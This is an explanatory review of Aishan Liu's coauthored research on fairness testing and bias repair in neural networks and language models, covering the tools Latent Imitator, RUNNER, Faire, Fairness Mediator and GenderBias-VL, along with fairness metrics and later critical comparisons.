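# Aishan Liu's research on fairness testing and bias repair in deep learning

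## What does fairness mean in this research, and what was Liu's part in it?

Aishan Liu is a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing who mainly studies how attackers can trick or sabotage AI systems and how engineers can make those systems more secure and robust. Liu has also worked with several teams of coauthors on unfair behaviour in neural networks, which are programs that learn from example data to sort inputs into classes, such as loan applicants into "approve" and "refuse". A network that learns from lopsided data or past human decisions can learn the prejudice in them. Fairness testing is the search for inputs on which a model discriminates, and bias repair is changing a trained model to remove the discrimination.

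Liu is an associate professor in Beihang's State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment, according to a personal homepage with news up to January 2025. Liu received a doctorate from Beihang in 2021 and spent time at the University of Sydney and Berkeley during the doctorate. The interests listed on the homepage include adversarial examples, backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model), model robustness and fairness testing. The dblp bibliography page *Aishan Liu* lists far more papers on attacks and defences than on fairness.

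Liu is not the first author of any of the five papers that matter here. In this field, the first author customarily does most of the hands-on work, while a corresponding author is responsible for the paper and has often supervised it. Liu's own list, *Selected Publications*, names Liu as a corresponding author of three of the five.

- Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, described a way to find discrimination in a model that a tester can only query. They presented it at ISSTA 2023, a conference on software testing. Yisong Xiao of Beihang is first author, and Liu and Xianglong Liu are the corresponding authors.
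- Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, proposed a training method that evens out robustness between classes. It appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2023. Five of the eight authors, including the first, worked at the company SenseTime. Liu is last and corresponding author.
- Faire is a repair method by a team under Tianlin Li, published in the journal *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* (online in 2023, in print in 2024). Liu is fifth of seven authors.
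- Li, Cao and colleagues, in *RUNNER*, presented another repair method at ICSE 2024, a software engineering conference. Li and Yue Cao share first authorship, Jian Zhang is the corresponding author, and Liu is sixth of eight.
- Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Mediator*, carried repair over to large language models, at ISSTA 2025. Xiao is again first author, with Liu second and corresponding.

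Faire and RUNNER are therefore Li's projects, to which Liu contributed.

### Individual fairness

All the work on social bias starts from a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender, race or age that a decision should not depend on. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, list categories that United States law protects, including race, sex, religion and disability status. They explain that deleting the attribute from the data often fails because other columns carry the same information. A single website visit reveals almost nothing about a person's gender, but a whole browsing history can reveal it, so a model trained without the gender column can still infer gender.

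Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people get similar decisions. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao and colleagues use a narrow version that a computer can check. A record x is a discriminatory instance for a model f if there is a second record x′ that differs from x only in a protected attribute, and f(x) ≠ f(x′). Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to a 40-year-old woman. A tester changes "female" to "male" in her record, keeps her age, income and credit history the same, and runs the model again. If the model now approves the loan, her original record is a discriminatory instance.

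The test is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing whether the woman would really have repaid. To score a whole model, Xiao and colleagues measure the share of discriminatory instances both in randomly generated records and in the original dataset.

A model that never receives gender as an input always passes the test, even if it has inferred gender from other columns, because changing gender cannot change its answer. Xiao and colleagues found average correlations of only 0.05 to 0.10 between the protected attributes and the other columns in their four datasets, which is somewhat reassuring. But the average can be low even if one column closely tracks gender, and many weakly correlated columns can together reveal it, as the browsing example shows.

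### Group fairness

Group fairness asks whether a model treats groups, such as men and women, equally on average. The simplest measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Li and colleagues write it ΔDP and Xiao and colleagues write it SPD, but it is the same quantity:

ΔDP = SPD = |P(ŷ = 1 | a = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | a = 1)|

Here ŷ = 1 is a favourable prediction and a is the group. If a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the gap is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. Some people prefer the ratio, which here is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Barocas and colleagues connect the ratio to the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of discrimination law, which this bank would fail because 0.75 is below 0.8.

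A model can have a parity gap of zero and still treat individuals differently because of their gender. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group live in cities and half in the countryside. The model approves all the men and none of the women in the cities, and does the reverse in the countryside. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, so the parity gap is zero, yet changing the gender on any one of the 200 applications would reverse the decision. Xiao and colleagues cite this kind of cancelling out as a reason to test individuals.

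A model can also satisfy individual fairness without satisfying group fairness, so neither implies the other. For example, a model that uses only income has no discriminatory instances with respect to gender, but it will still approve more men if the men in the data earn more.

The parity gap also ignores who deserved approval. The equalized odds gap brings that in, using two rates for each group. In the loan case, the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share approved among people who would in fact repay, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share approved among people who would not. Li and colleagues add the two differences together:

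ΔEO = |TPR₀ − TPR₁| + |FPR₀ − FPR₁|

Xiao and colleagues average the two gaps instead of adding them and call the result AOD, so AOD is half of ΔEO. With true-positive rates of 0.90 for men and 0.80 for women, and false-positive rates of 0.20 and 0.15, ΔEO is 0.15 and AOD is 0.075. Percentage improvements are the same in both measures, but a reader has to double an AOD from *Latent Imitator* before comparing it with a ΔEO from *RUNNER*.

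Language models need a different definition, because a chatbot usually doesn't approve or refuse anybody. In *Fairness Mediator*, Xiao and colleagues look at which social group a model is likely to name next after a loaded phrase. Given an unfinished sentence about who carried out some violence, a fair model by their definition assigns the same probability to "Muslim" as to "Christian" or any other religious group. This definition covers associations inside the model and doesn't directly restrict decisions about people.

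### Why parity and odds conflict

A bank usually can't have both a zero parity gap and a zero odds gap, because groups tend to differ in their base rates, the share of each group that really belongs in the favourable class. In the earlier example, if 60 of the 100 men and 45 of the 100 women would repay, a perfect model approves exactly those people. It makes no errors in either group, so its odds gap is zero, but its parity gap is 0.15.

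Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a short proof of the general case, which others had reached before them by a different route. Let p be a group's base rate. Its approval rate is made up of the good payers whom the model approves and the bad payers whom it approves by mistake:

approval rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

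Now assume equalized odds, so that both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's leaves

difference in approval rates = (p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, people who would repay have the same chance of approval as people who would not, so the bank's decisions are no better than random.

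Bargh and colleagues compare three possible classifiers that pick mortgage applications for a closer look. Their example has 8,000 applications, 6,000 from people with long work experience and 2,000 from young workers. One third of the experienced group repays on time, compared with one tenth of the young group. Among people who repay on time, each classifier picks the same share from both groups.

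| Classifier | Good payers picked | Others picked, experienced / young | All applicants picked, experienced / young |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| B | 70% | 30% / 30% | 43% / 34% |
| C | 70% | 10% / 26% | 30% / 30% |

Classifier A meets every fairness criterion but approves applicants at random. Classifier B is useful and has equal error rates, but it has a parity gap of about 0.09. Classifier C approves both groups at the same overall rate, but only because a young applicant who won't pay on time is about two and a half times as likely to be approved as an experienced one who won't.

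No repair method can avoid this conflict, because it follows from arithmetic. The conflict can be small, though. With base rates only 0.05 apart and a TPR 0.6 above the FPR, equalized odds leaves a parity gap of just 0.03. In *RUNNER*, Li and colleagues accept the conflict and run their method separately for each measure, so their best parity and equalized odds results shouldn't be read as properties of one repaired network.

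Which measure is better depends on the case, and both have known weaknesses. Barocas and colleagues point out that a company can satisfy parity by hiring from two groups at the same rate, even if it chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other, setting up the second group to do badly. Equalized odds would detect this, but it needs trustworthy records of who deserved what. If those records reflect old injustices, equal error rates measured against them mean little. Parity needs no such records, which Bargh and colleagues give as one reason for its popularity with regulators.

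Unequal error rates can matter a lot to the people who are misjudged. Bargh and colleagues cite COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. It wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and it wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants.

### Adversarial examples and robust fairness

The methods in these papers borrow heavily from Liu's main field. A model with two classes divides the space of possible inputs into two regions, separated by a surface called the decision boundary. Each loan applicant is a point in that space. A small edit to an application, such as swapping one protected attribute, can change the model's decision only if the applicant is close to the boundary. This is why Xiao and colleagues search for discriminatory instances there.

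Attackers use the same geometry to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model f misclassifies them. The attacker adds a change δ to an input x that the model classifies correctly, keeps the size of δ within a limit ε, and succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). In their image experiments, Sun and colleagues set ε at 8/255, so each colour value in a picture could change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people hardly notice.

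How an attacker finds δ depends on their access to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker can see inside the model and compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to the input raises the model's error fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes one step that way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, after each, pulls the input back within the limit ε. In the black-box setting, the attacker typically sees only the outputs and has to learn by trying different inputs. Fairness testing also has white-box and black-box settings.

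A discriminatory instance is closely related to an adversarial example, but the only change allowed is to the protected attribute, so moving from security research to fairness testing was probably a short step. *Fairness Mediator* explicitly borrows from security research by applying PGD-style steps to the model's internal signals to even out its associations.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. Formally it is a minimum over a maximum:

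min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner part looks for the change δ that most increases the error, measured by ℓ, on training example xᵢ, whose correct label is yᵢ. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce that error. In practice, the training program alternates between the two, attacking each batch of examples with PGD and then updating the network on the results.

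*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) first documented that adversarial training can make a network much less accurate on some classes than on others, and much easier to attack on those classes. Using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, Sun and colleagues found that a network did markedly worse on cats after adversarial training, although ordinary training had given similar accuracy for every class. Researchers call this the robust fairness problem. Robust fairness means equal accuracy and equal resistance to attack across classes.

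The name "robust fairness" can be confusing because the concept involves no protected attribute, and its "groups" are the model's possible answers. A loan model could be equally accurate and equally hard to attack on people who repay and people who default, and still approve far fewer women than men.

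## How can a tester find discrimination in a model that can only be queried?

A tester who can only query a model can still look for discriminatory instances by changing a record's protected attribute and checking whether the model's answer changes. The hard part is choosing which records to try. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) gives the example of a dataset with only 19 columns that allows about 4 × 10¹⁵ different records. Nobody can test them all, so testing tools differ mainly in how they search.

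### Earlier tools

Themis, one of the first tools, generates records at random. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (2018) introduced Aequitas, which also starts at random but then searches around each discriminatory instance it finds, because its neighbours are often discriminatory too. Most later tools kept this division into a "global" search for starting points (seeds) and a "local" search around them. SG builds a small decision tree that approximates the tested model near a given record, then generates records to follow each branch. ExpGA picks its seeds with a similar explanation method, then runs a genetic algorithm that mixes and mutates them and keeps the promising results.

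These four are black-box tools. The white-box tools ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair use gradients to move records towards the decision boundary. EIDIG saves time by reusing information from earlier steps, and NeuronFair computes gradients only for the neurons it identifies as biased. None of the three works on models without gradients, such as random forests (collections of decision trees).

Xiao and colleagues object that all these tools count any record that flips the model's answer, even if it describes an unlikely person, such as a 10-year-old who is granted a loan. A bank would learn very little about how its model treats customers from finding that it treats 10-year-old boys and girls differently.

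### How Latent Imitator works

Latent Imitator is designed to search only among realistic records. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a fake record, and the discriminator learns to distinguish fake records from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing records. Xiao and colleagues used CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables, which took 13 minutes on average to train.

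The tool then works in the space of latent vectors:

1. It draws a million random latent vectors, turns them into records and asks the tested model to classify each one.
2. It keeps the vectors whose records the model classified with a confidence above 0.7, and resamples them to get 50,000 for each answer. A linear support vector machine, a simple classifier, then finds a flat surface that separates the two groups. This surface is the surrogate boundary, a rough copy of the model's decision boundary.
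3. It moves each vector straight onto the surrogate boundary in one step.
4. It places two more candidates a distance λ to either side, because the real boundary is curved and the flat copy will often miss it slightly.
5. It turns the candidates into records, changes the protected attribute in each and compares the model's answers. Once one of the three turns out to be discriminatory, it skips the rest.

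If the surrogate boundary is w·z + b = 0, dividing w and b by the length of w gives a unit vector wᵤ and a constant bᵤ. The projection and the two extra candidates are

z₀ = z − (wᵤ·z + bᵤ) wᵤ  and  z± = z₀ ± λwᵤ

Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the random vector is z = (3, 4). The length of w is 5, so wᵤ = (0.6, 0.8) and bᵤ = −1. The distance from z to the boundary is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 4. Moving back by 4 along wᵤ gives z₀ = (3, 4) − (2.4, 3.2) = (0.6, 0.8), which is on the boundary because 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 − 5 = 0. With λ = 0.3, the other two candidates are (0.78, 1.04) and (0.42, 0.56).

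The white-box tools take many small steps and recalculate the direction at each one, so a single subtraction saves a lot of time. Answers are easier to flip near the boundary. Records there may also be realistic, because research cited by Xiao and colleagues suggests that a trained model's boundary runs close to most of the natural data.

This black-box method still requires real data to train the GAN, confidence scores as well as yes-or-no answers from the model, and a million queries before the search begins. A bank's own engineers would meet these requirements, but an outside auditor might not.

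### What the experiments found

Xiao and colleagues compared Latent Imitator with the six tools above other than Themis on four public datasets. Adult is used to predict high incomes, Credit to predict credit risk, Bank to predict which clients will open a term deposit, and Meps to predict health care needs. Combining these datasets with gender, race or age as the protected attribute gave seven tests. They gave each tool an hour and up to a million test records, and averaged the results of five runs.

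On neural networks, Latent Imitator found 149,711 discriminatory instances on average. ExpGA came second with about 50,000, and NeuronFair found about 8,300. The paper's headline figure of 9.42 times as many instances is an average over all the rivals, including Aequitas, which found only about 2,450. In Aequitas's own evaluation, up to 70% of the inputs it generated were discriminatory, so these tools' results depend heavily on the setup. It is fairer to say that Latent Imitator found three times as many instances as the best rival, though the gap varied. On Credit with gender, Latent Imitator and ExpGA were almost level, at 164,569 and 158,687. On Adult with gender and on Meps, ExpGA found instances at nearly the same rate per second but finished its search in under 20 minutes.

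The counts also look less impressive compared with random generation. Before any retraining, 25.79% of randomly generated records were discriminatory for the Bank network. At that rate, a million random records would contain about 258,000 discriminatory instances, while Latent Imitator found 145,901. On Credit with age, the random rate was 42%, which would give 420,000 per million, while Latent Imitator found 261,504. This comparison is rough because Latent Imitator may not have completed its million tests in the hour. But finding many discriminatory instances clearly isn't hard when a model discriminates this much. *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (2026) argues more generally against reducing fairness testing to a single metric.

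The better argument for Latent Imitator is that its test records are more realistic. Xiao and colleagues scored each tool's output by how closely the values in each column, and the relationships between pairs of columns, matched the original data. Latent Imitator scored between 80% and 83% in every test, compared with averages of about 69% for the white-box tools and 49% to 58% for the black-box ones. The gap is large, but Latent Imitator uses a GAN, which is trained to reproduce exactly these patterns. The score also applies to a whole batch of records, so a high-scoring batch can still include some people who could not exist.

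Two further checks show which parts of the method matter. Replacing the surrogate boundary with a random one on Adult reduced the average count from 56,637 to 8,418. Setting λ to zero roughly halved the counts across the seven tests, though some of that loss is probably due to fewer attempts, since the three candidates are the same record at λ = 0.

The surrogate fits some models badly. The researchers measured the fit by AUC, where 50% is no better than chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. For neural networks, it was at least 84% on three datasets but only 67.82% on Credit, which they attribute to the network overfitting to just 600 records. Yet the search found the most discriminatory cases on Credit, probably because that network discriminated so often that even a poorly guided search could find them.

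Latent Imitator can also test image models, where there is no gender column to edit. Xiao and colleagues fitted a second flat surface that separates male from female faces in latent space, and reflected each vector across it to switch the gender. They tested a smile detector trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. In an hour of testing, about 5,000 of 50,000 test cases were discriminatory, and the detector tended to detect smiles on women's faces but not on the matching men's. The reflection may have sometimes altered the smile along with the gender, in which case the different answers were correct.

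### Retraining on the instances

A tester who has found discriminatory instances can add them to the training data and retrain the model. Xiao and colleagues added a random selection of these instances, equal in number to 30% of the original dataset. On Bank, the share of random records that were discriminatory fell from 25.79% to 13.15%, while accuracy fell from 93.65% to 92.50%. Retraining on instances from ExpGA or NeuronFair only reduced the share to about 24%. This is good evidence that realistic instances are more useful for retraining, although a 13% share is still high.

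Group fairness improved only slightly. The paper reports average improvements of 9.86% in the demographic parity gap and 28.38% in the equalized odds gap, but in absolute terms these are only about 0.02 and 0.03. On Bank, the parity gap fell from 0.23 to 0.21. This isn't too surprising, because retraining on individual cases doesn't directly bring two groups' approval rates closer together.

### Later tests

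The most thorough later comparison is much less favorable to Latent Imitator. In *Dissecting Global Search*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it against their own black-box tool, GRFT, and four others. Tianlin Li is an author of both papers, so the team knew the method. They let each tool finish its search instead of stopping it after an hour. On unrepaired networks, Latent Imitator found 11,849 instances on average, against 145,420 for EIDIG and 358,843 for GRFT.

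More time helps slow tools like EIDIG, which needed about three hours per model. But it can't explain why Latent Imitator's own counts fell so far on the same datasets:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Latent Imitator's count in Xiao and colleagues | Latent Imitator's count in Quan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 86,065 | 30,194 |
| Adult, race | 132,018 | 17,848 |
| Adult, age | 148,221 | 3,886 |
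| Credit, gender | 164,569 | 10,724 |
| Credit, age | 261,504 | 0 |
| Bank, age | 145,901 | 16,809 |

The average of 11,849 leaves out the zero and would be about 11,100 with it. Some difference is to be expected, because Quan and colleagues trained their own networks and the two teams may have started the tool from different numbers of latent vectors. Quan and colleagues also point to weaknesses in the method. GAN training is unstable, and on some repaired networks the tool couldn't produce a surrogate boundary. They add that the GAN doesn't always match the real boundary, although the approach assumes it does. Latent Imitator did better on one set of fairer networks, where it found more instances than ADF, EIDIG or ExpGA but far fewer than GRFT.

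GRFT is simpler than most competing methods. Quan and colleagues noticed that, with a fixed budget, a search finds more discriminatory instances if it uses more seeds and searches less around each one. EIDIG found 15,438 instances with 100 seeds and 1,000 local steps per seed, and 24,834 with 500 seeds and 200 steps per seed. GRFT therefore concentrates on the global phase, where a genetic algorithm selects for records whose output probabilities shift the most when the protected attribute changes. The local phase only makes small random changes. On the unrepaired networks, GRFT took 68 seconds on average, compared with 26 minutes for Latent Imitator.

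The claim about realism is harder to settle. Quan and colleagues measured how far each tool's instances were from the original Adult data and found small distances for every method. Their results don't show Latent Imitator's advantage, but they don't strictly contradict the results from Xiao's team, which used a different measure.

In *Cobweb*, Guo, Zhao and Song (2025) reward a black-box search for reaching thinly covered regions, so that it doesn't keep finding near-copies of the same case. For models built from decision trees, *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a method that maps the whole set of discriminatory inputs and then samples from it. The method found 63 times as many discriminatory inputs as ExpGA in a small fraction of the time. Latent Imitator found about 2.5 times as many as ExpGA on random forests in its original experiments, so it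 would probably find far fewer than the newer method, although the tree-ensemble study didn't compare the two directly.

### The trouble with changing one attribute

Latent Imitator uses a GAN to generate a realistic record, then changes only the protected attribute, so the second record in the pair may not be realistic. *FairLay-ML* (2024) gives the example of changing "male" to "female" while the relationship column still contains "husband". The model's answer may then change only because the record makes no sense, which would be a false alarm. The test can also miss discrimination that would appear if the related columns changed too.

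A preliminary evaluation by Kitamura, Amasaki and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Individual Fairness Testing with Data Validity*, suggests that many of the instances that leading tools find are invalid. The researchers want testers to count only valid instances.

One remedy is to change the related columns too. *Fairness Invariants* (2026), which uses Latent Imitator as one of its sources of discriminatory instances, does this for some of the programs it tests. Du and Chen use a causal model to find the column that the protected attribute most strongly affects, such as marital status for age in Adult, and let both vary between the two records. Adding this to existing tools improved them in 93% of 1,296 cases. Some of that improvement may come from the looser definition of discrimination, which naturally counts more pairs as discriminatory. Two people who differ in both age and marital status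 may get different answers for a reason unrelated to age.

### GenderBias-VL

*GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same method of changing one thing to test vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Aishan Liu was second author of the preprint (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and is eighth of nine authors on the journal version, and Xianglong Liu is the journal version's corresponding author.

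In the benchmark, a model must choose between two similar occupations that men and women hold in very different proportions in the United States, such as chief executive and executive secretary. An image generator makes a picture of a male chief executive, for example, and an editing model turns the man into a woman while keeping much of the rest of the picture. Automatic filters discard pictures that don't show exactly one person of the intended gender. The wording of the question also changes, from "the male's occupation" to "the female's occupation". Other versions change only the picture or only the wording. The benchmark contains 34,581 pairs of questions covering 177 occupations.

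The bias score is the average shift in probability towards the stereotype. Suppose a model gives "chief executive" a probability of 80% for the man and 70% for the woman. For pictures of secretaries, it gives "executive secretary" 60% for the man and 72% for the woman. The shifts are 10 and 12 points, so the bias score for that pair is 11 points.

Across the 15 open models in the preprint, the average shift was 3.09 points, but some pairs were far worse, with the largest shift reaching 37 points for dentist and dental hygienist. The models' biases also tracked the real gender balance of occupations, with an average correlation of 0.68. The journal version extends the test to 19 open models. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied 22 open models in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* and also found that they reproduce real occupational imbalances,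 so the general finding looks solid.

The preprint also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini-Pro, on the ten most biased pairs. Gemini-Pro showed nearly three times as much bias as GPT-4o.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become more capable. Guessing may explain part of this trend. For example, the accuracy of LLaVA1.5-7B changed by 96 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two options, which means the model almost always picked the option in the same position, whatever the picture showed. Such a model scores low on bias because its answers barely depend on the person pictured, so its low score shouldn't count as evidence of fairness.

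The researchers acknowledge that their image generators may be biased, that the benchmark treats gender as binary, and that American labour statistics reflect only part of the world. The edits may also change more than gender. Hirota and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* that masking a tenth of the objects in a picture, or slightly blurring the background, could shift bias scores on other benchmarks by up to 175%. Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, try to avoid this by editing only the faces in real photographs, so that clothing and background stay the same.

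## Can bias be repaired inside a trained network?

When a network is retrained on discriminatory instances, the training process determines what changes inside it. Repair methods intervene more directly. A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes on a single number, called its activation. If some neurons mostly carry information about gender, an engineer might be able to weaken them and leave the rest unchanged.

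### Adding a check after each layer

Faire's approach comes from ordinary program repair. Suppose a program divides a shop's daily revenue by its number of customers and crashes on a day with no customers. A programmer finds the faulty line and adds a condition so that the program divides only when there is at least one customer.

Faire analyses the neurons in a discriminatory network to find which ones produce features related to a protected attribute, such as gender, and which ones produce features related to the task, such as predicting income. It then adds a "condition layer" after each hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). The condition layer weakens the signals from the gender neurons and strengthens those from the income neurons before they reach the next layer.

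The analogy is fairly loose because a neuron rarely carries only one kind of information. For example, working hours help predict income but also differ on average between men and women, so a neuron that tracks them is related to both income and sex.

Unlike retraining, Faire needs no generated discriminatory instances. The team reports a best repair rate of over 99% and repair times of at most 340 seconds. The repair rate is apparently the share of discriminatory instances that the repair fixes. An anonymous website, *Repairing Fairness of Neural Networks via Neuron Condition Synthesis*, has almost the same title and summary as the Faire paper and is probably its supplement. The tests there use six-layer networks for Census (another name for Adult), Bank and LSAC, a dataset about American law students. On Census, the repair rate ranged from about 60% to 99.7%, depending on two settings that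 determine which neurons count as responsible, while accuracy stayed around 83%. The repair rate averaged above 95% for race alone but fell as low as 61% for age and race combined.

Quan and colleagues, two of whom were also on the Faire team, later retested networks that Faire had repaired. They report in their online supplement, *Performance of GRFT across Vanilla and Repaired Models*, that testing tools still found a considerable number of discriminatory instances in those networks. They were also promoting their own repair method, which trains a network to give more similar outputs for the two records in a discriminatory pair. After that repair, their search tool GRFT found about 2,850 instances per network, 60.5% fewer than after retraining on records with the protected attribute flipped.

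Their results also show that a count of discriminatory instances can mislead. One of the older repair methods left none on Credit and COMPAS, but only because the repaired networks gave everyone the same prediction.

### Evening out neurons between groups

RUNNER aims at group fairness. To find the neurons behind a gap between groups, it estimates how much the gap would change if each neuron disappeared. The parity gap itself is awkward to use for this, because a tiny change to a weight usually changes no decisions, so the gradient is zero. Li and colleagues therefore use the difference in the network's average scores:

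Gap = |average of f(x) in group 0 − average of f(x) in group 1|

Removing the neurons one by one and measuring the gap each time would be slow in a large network, so they approximate. The gradient ∂Gap/∂w gives the change in the gap per unit of change in a neuron's weight w. Setting w to zero therefore lowers the gap by about w × ∂Gap/∂w, and the neuron's importance is the square of that:

importance = (w × ∂Gap/∂w)²

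If a neuron has a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4, removing it would shrink the gap by about 0.2, and its importance is the square of that number, 0.04. A neuron with a weight of −0.5 and the same gradient also scores 0.04, although removing it would widen the gap. The formula therefore finds neurons that affect the gap in either direction. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the square, so it would favour only neurons whose removal would shrink the gap.

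RUNNER selects the top-scoring neurons in each layer and retrains the network with an added penalty:

loss = classification error + λ × Σ |average activation in group 0 − average activation in group 1|

The sum covers the selected neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a selected neuron has an average activation of 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women, it adds 0.3λ to the loss, so training pushes the two averages closer together. For the equalized odds gap, RUNNER compares the groups within each true class, such as people who repay and people who don't. Retraining updates every weight and can make other neurons unfair, so RUNNER repeats the diagnosis in every round.

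| Dataset | Measure | Gap before | Gap with RUNNER | Accuracy before | Accuracy with RUNNER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | ΔDP | 0.170 | 0.048 | 0.850 | 0.838 |
| COMPAS | ΔDP | 0.174 | 0.006 | 0.655 | 0.649 |
| Credit | ΔDP | 0.134 | 0.056 | 0.682 | 0.654 |
| LSAC | ΔDP | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| Adult | ΔEO | 0.096 | 0.082 | 0.850 | 0.813 |
| COMPAS | ΔEO | 0.348 | 0.046 | 0.653 | 0.651 |
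| Credit | ΔEO | 0.343 | 0.179 | 0.650 | 0.660 |
| LSAC | ΔEO | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.841 | 0.671 |

The parity results on Adult and COMPAS are very good. The equalized odds result on LSAC is very poor, because accuracy fell by 17 points while fairness improved by only 0.006, well within the variation between runs. The accuracy probably fell because RUNNER trains on equal numbers from each true class in this setting, although far more law students pass the bar exam than fail it. Li and colleagues emphasise average precision instead, which measures how well the network ranks people. On LSAC it fell only from 0.925 to 0.908, so the network still ranked students well but set the cutoff between pass and fail badly.

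The paper's headline improvement of 79.3% is measured against the next-best method on COMPAS, where RUNNER's parity gap was 0.006 and the other method's was 0.029. This is the best of the eight cases in the table. Compared with the unrepaired network, RUNNER reduced the gap by about 97%.

RUNNER was faster than the earlier repair method *FairNeuron* (2022), which looks for neurons where accuracy and fairness conflict, then selectively switches neurons off during training. Li and colleagues report average times of 341.7 seconds for FairNeuron and 29.65 seconds for RUNNER. The FairNeuron times in their table average 358.5 seconds because they give two different figures for the Adult dataset, but RUNNER is more than ten times faster either way. Its advantage over adversarial training for fairness, in which a second network is trained to predict the protected attribute, is modest, since that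 method took about 41 seconds.

The FairNeuron and RUNNER teams got different results with FairNeuron. *FairNeuron* reports the best fairness among the methods compared on Census and COMPAS. In the RUNNER experiments, the method left the parity gap on Adult unchanged and widened the one on COMPAS from 0.174 to 0.190. Differences in tuning may explain this, since FairNeuron has two settings whose values users must search for. This conflict is a good reason to be careful with any comparison run by a method's competitors.

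RUNNER reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.496 to 0.050 in a network that predicts whether a face in a CelebA photograph is "attractive", and accuracy rose. But simply showing the network more examples from the rarer groups reduced the gap to 0.056. RUNNER barely changed the parity gap for predicting wavy hair.

Bias can be spread across much of a network rather than confined to a few neurons that an engineer could fix. On CelebA, the differences between groups were mainly in the top fifth of neurons by importance, but on Adult they were much more spread out, averaging 0.076 in the top fifth and 0.070 in the next fifth. RUNNER also achieved its lowest parity gap on Adult, 0.023, when it selected half of all the neurons.

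FAIRER, which Li, Liu and four coauthors presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2023, also addresses group fairness. It is meant to even out a network's results across groups and to make the network's internal decision process the same for each group.

In *FairFLRep*, Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) find the weights that contribute most to a network's unfair behaviour and adjust them, because retraining the whole network takes a lot of computation and may miss the source of the bias. They tested the method on four face-image datasets and four tabular datasets, and report that it produced consistently fairer results than existing methods such as Arachne, a general repair tool, while preserving accuracy. It worked best when fairness guided both the search for the weights and their adjustment. Neuron-level repair is still developing and relies on trial and measurement.

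### Repairing a language model as it answers

Fairness Mediator changes a language model's activations while the model generates an answer, without changing its weights. Each layer of the model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that seems to store associations. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", certain MLPs receive activations that represent the Space Needle and produce activations that represent Seattle. Xiao and colleagues suspected that models store stereotypes in the same way.

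Their method works as follows for the link between violence and Muslims:

1. The researchers ask ChatGPT for stereotypes about Muslims, and the list includes violence. They then ask for sentences such as "The violence was carried out by a Muslim" and cut off the last word. With up to 100 concepts and ten sentences each, they get about 1,000 prompts per protected attribute.
2. They give each prompt to the model. They record the activations in every MLP layer and the probability that the next word is "Muslim", "Christian" or another religious group.
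3. For each layer, they train a small network called a prober to predict those probabilities from the activations. They keep the layers whose probers work best, which is 9 of the 32 layers in the smaller models.
4. When the model later answers a question, the probers estimate which groups its activations favour. If the estimates are uneven, the method applies PGD steps to the activations until the estimates are nearly equal.

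The method measures unevenness with the KL divergence, which for n groups with probabilities pᵢ is Σ pᵢ ln(n pᵢ). If a prober gives three religious groups 70%, 20% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.30. The steps stop when it falls below 0.03, so the final probabilities need only be roughly equal, such as 44%, 31% and 25%.

Xiao and colleagues tested four LLaMA chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine protected attributes. Each question offers two social groups and "Unknown" as answers. Some questions give enough context to answer them, while others are ambiguous. For questions with enough context, the bias score is twice the share of stereotypical answers among all answers other than "Unknown", minus one. If 60 of 100 such answers follow the stereotype, the score is 20%. For ambiguous questions, the researchers multiply this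 score by the model's error rate.

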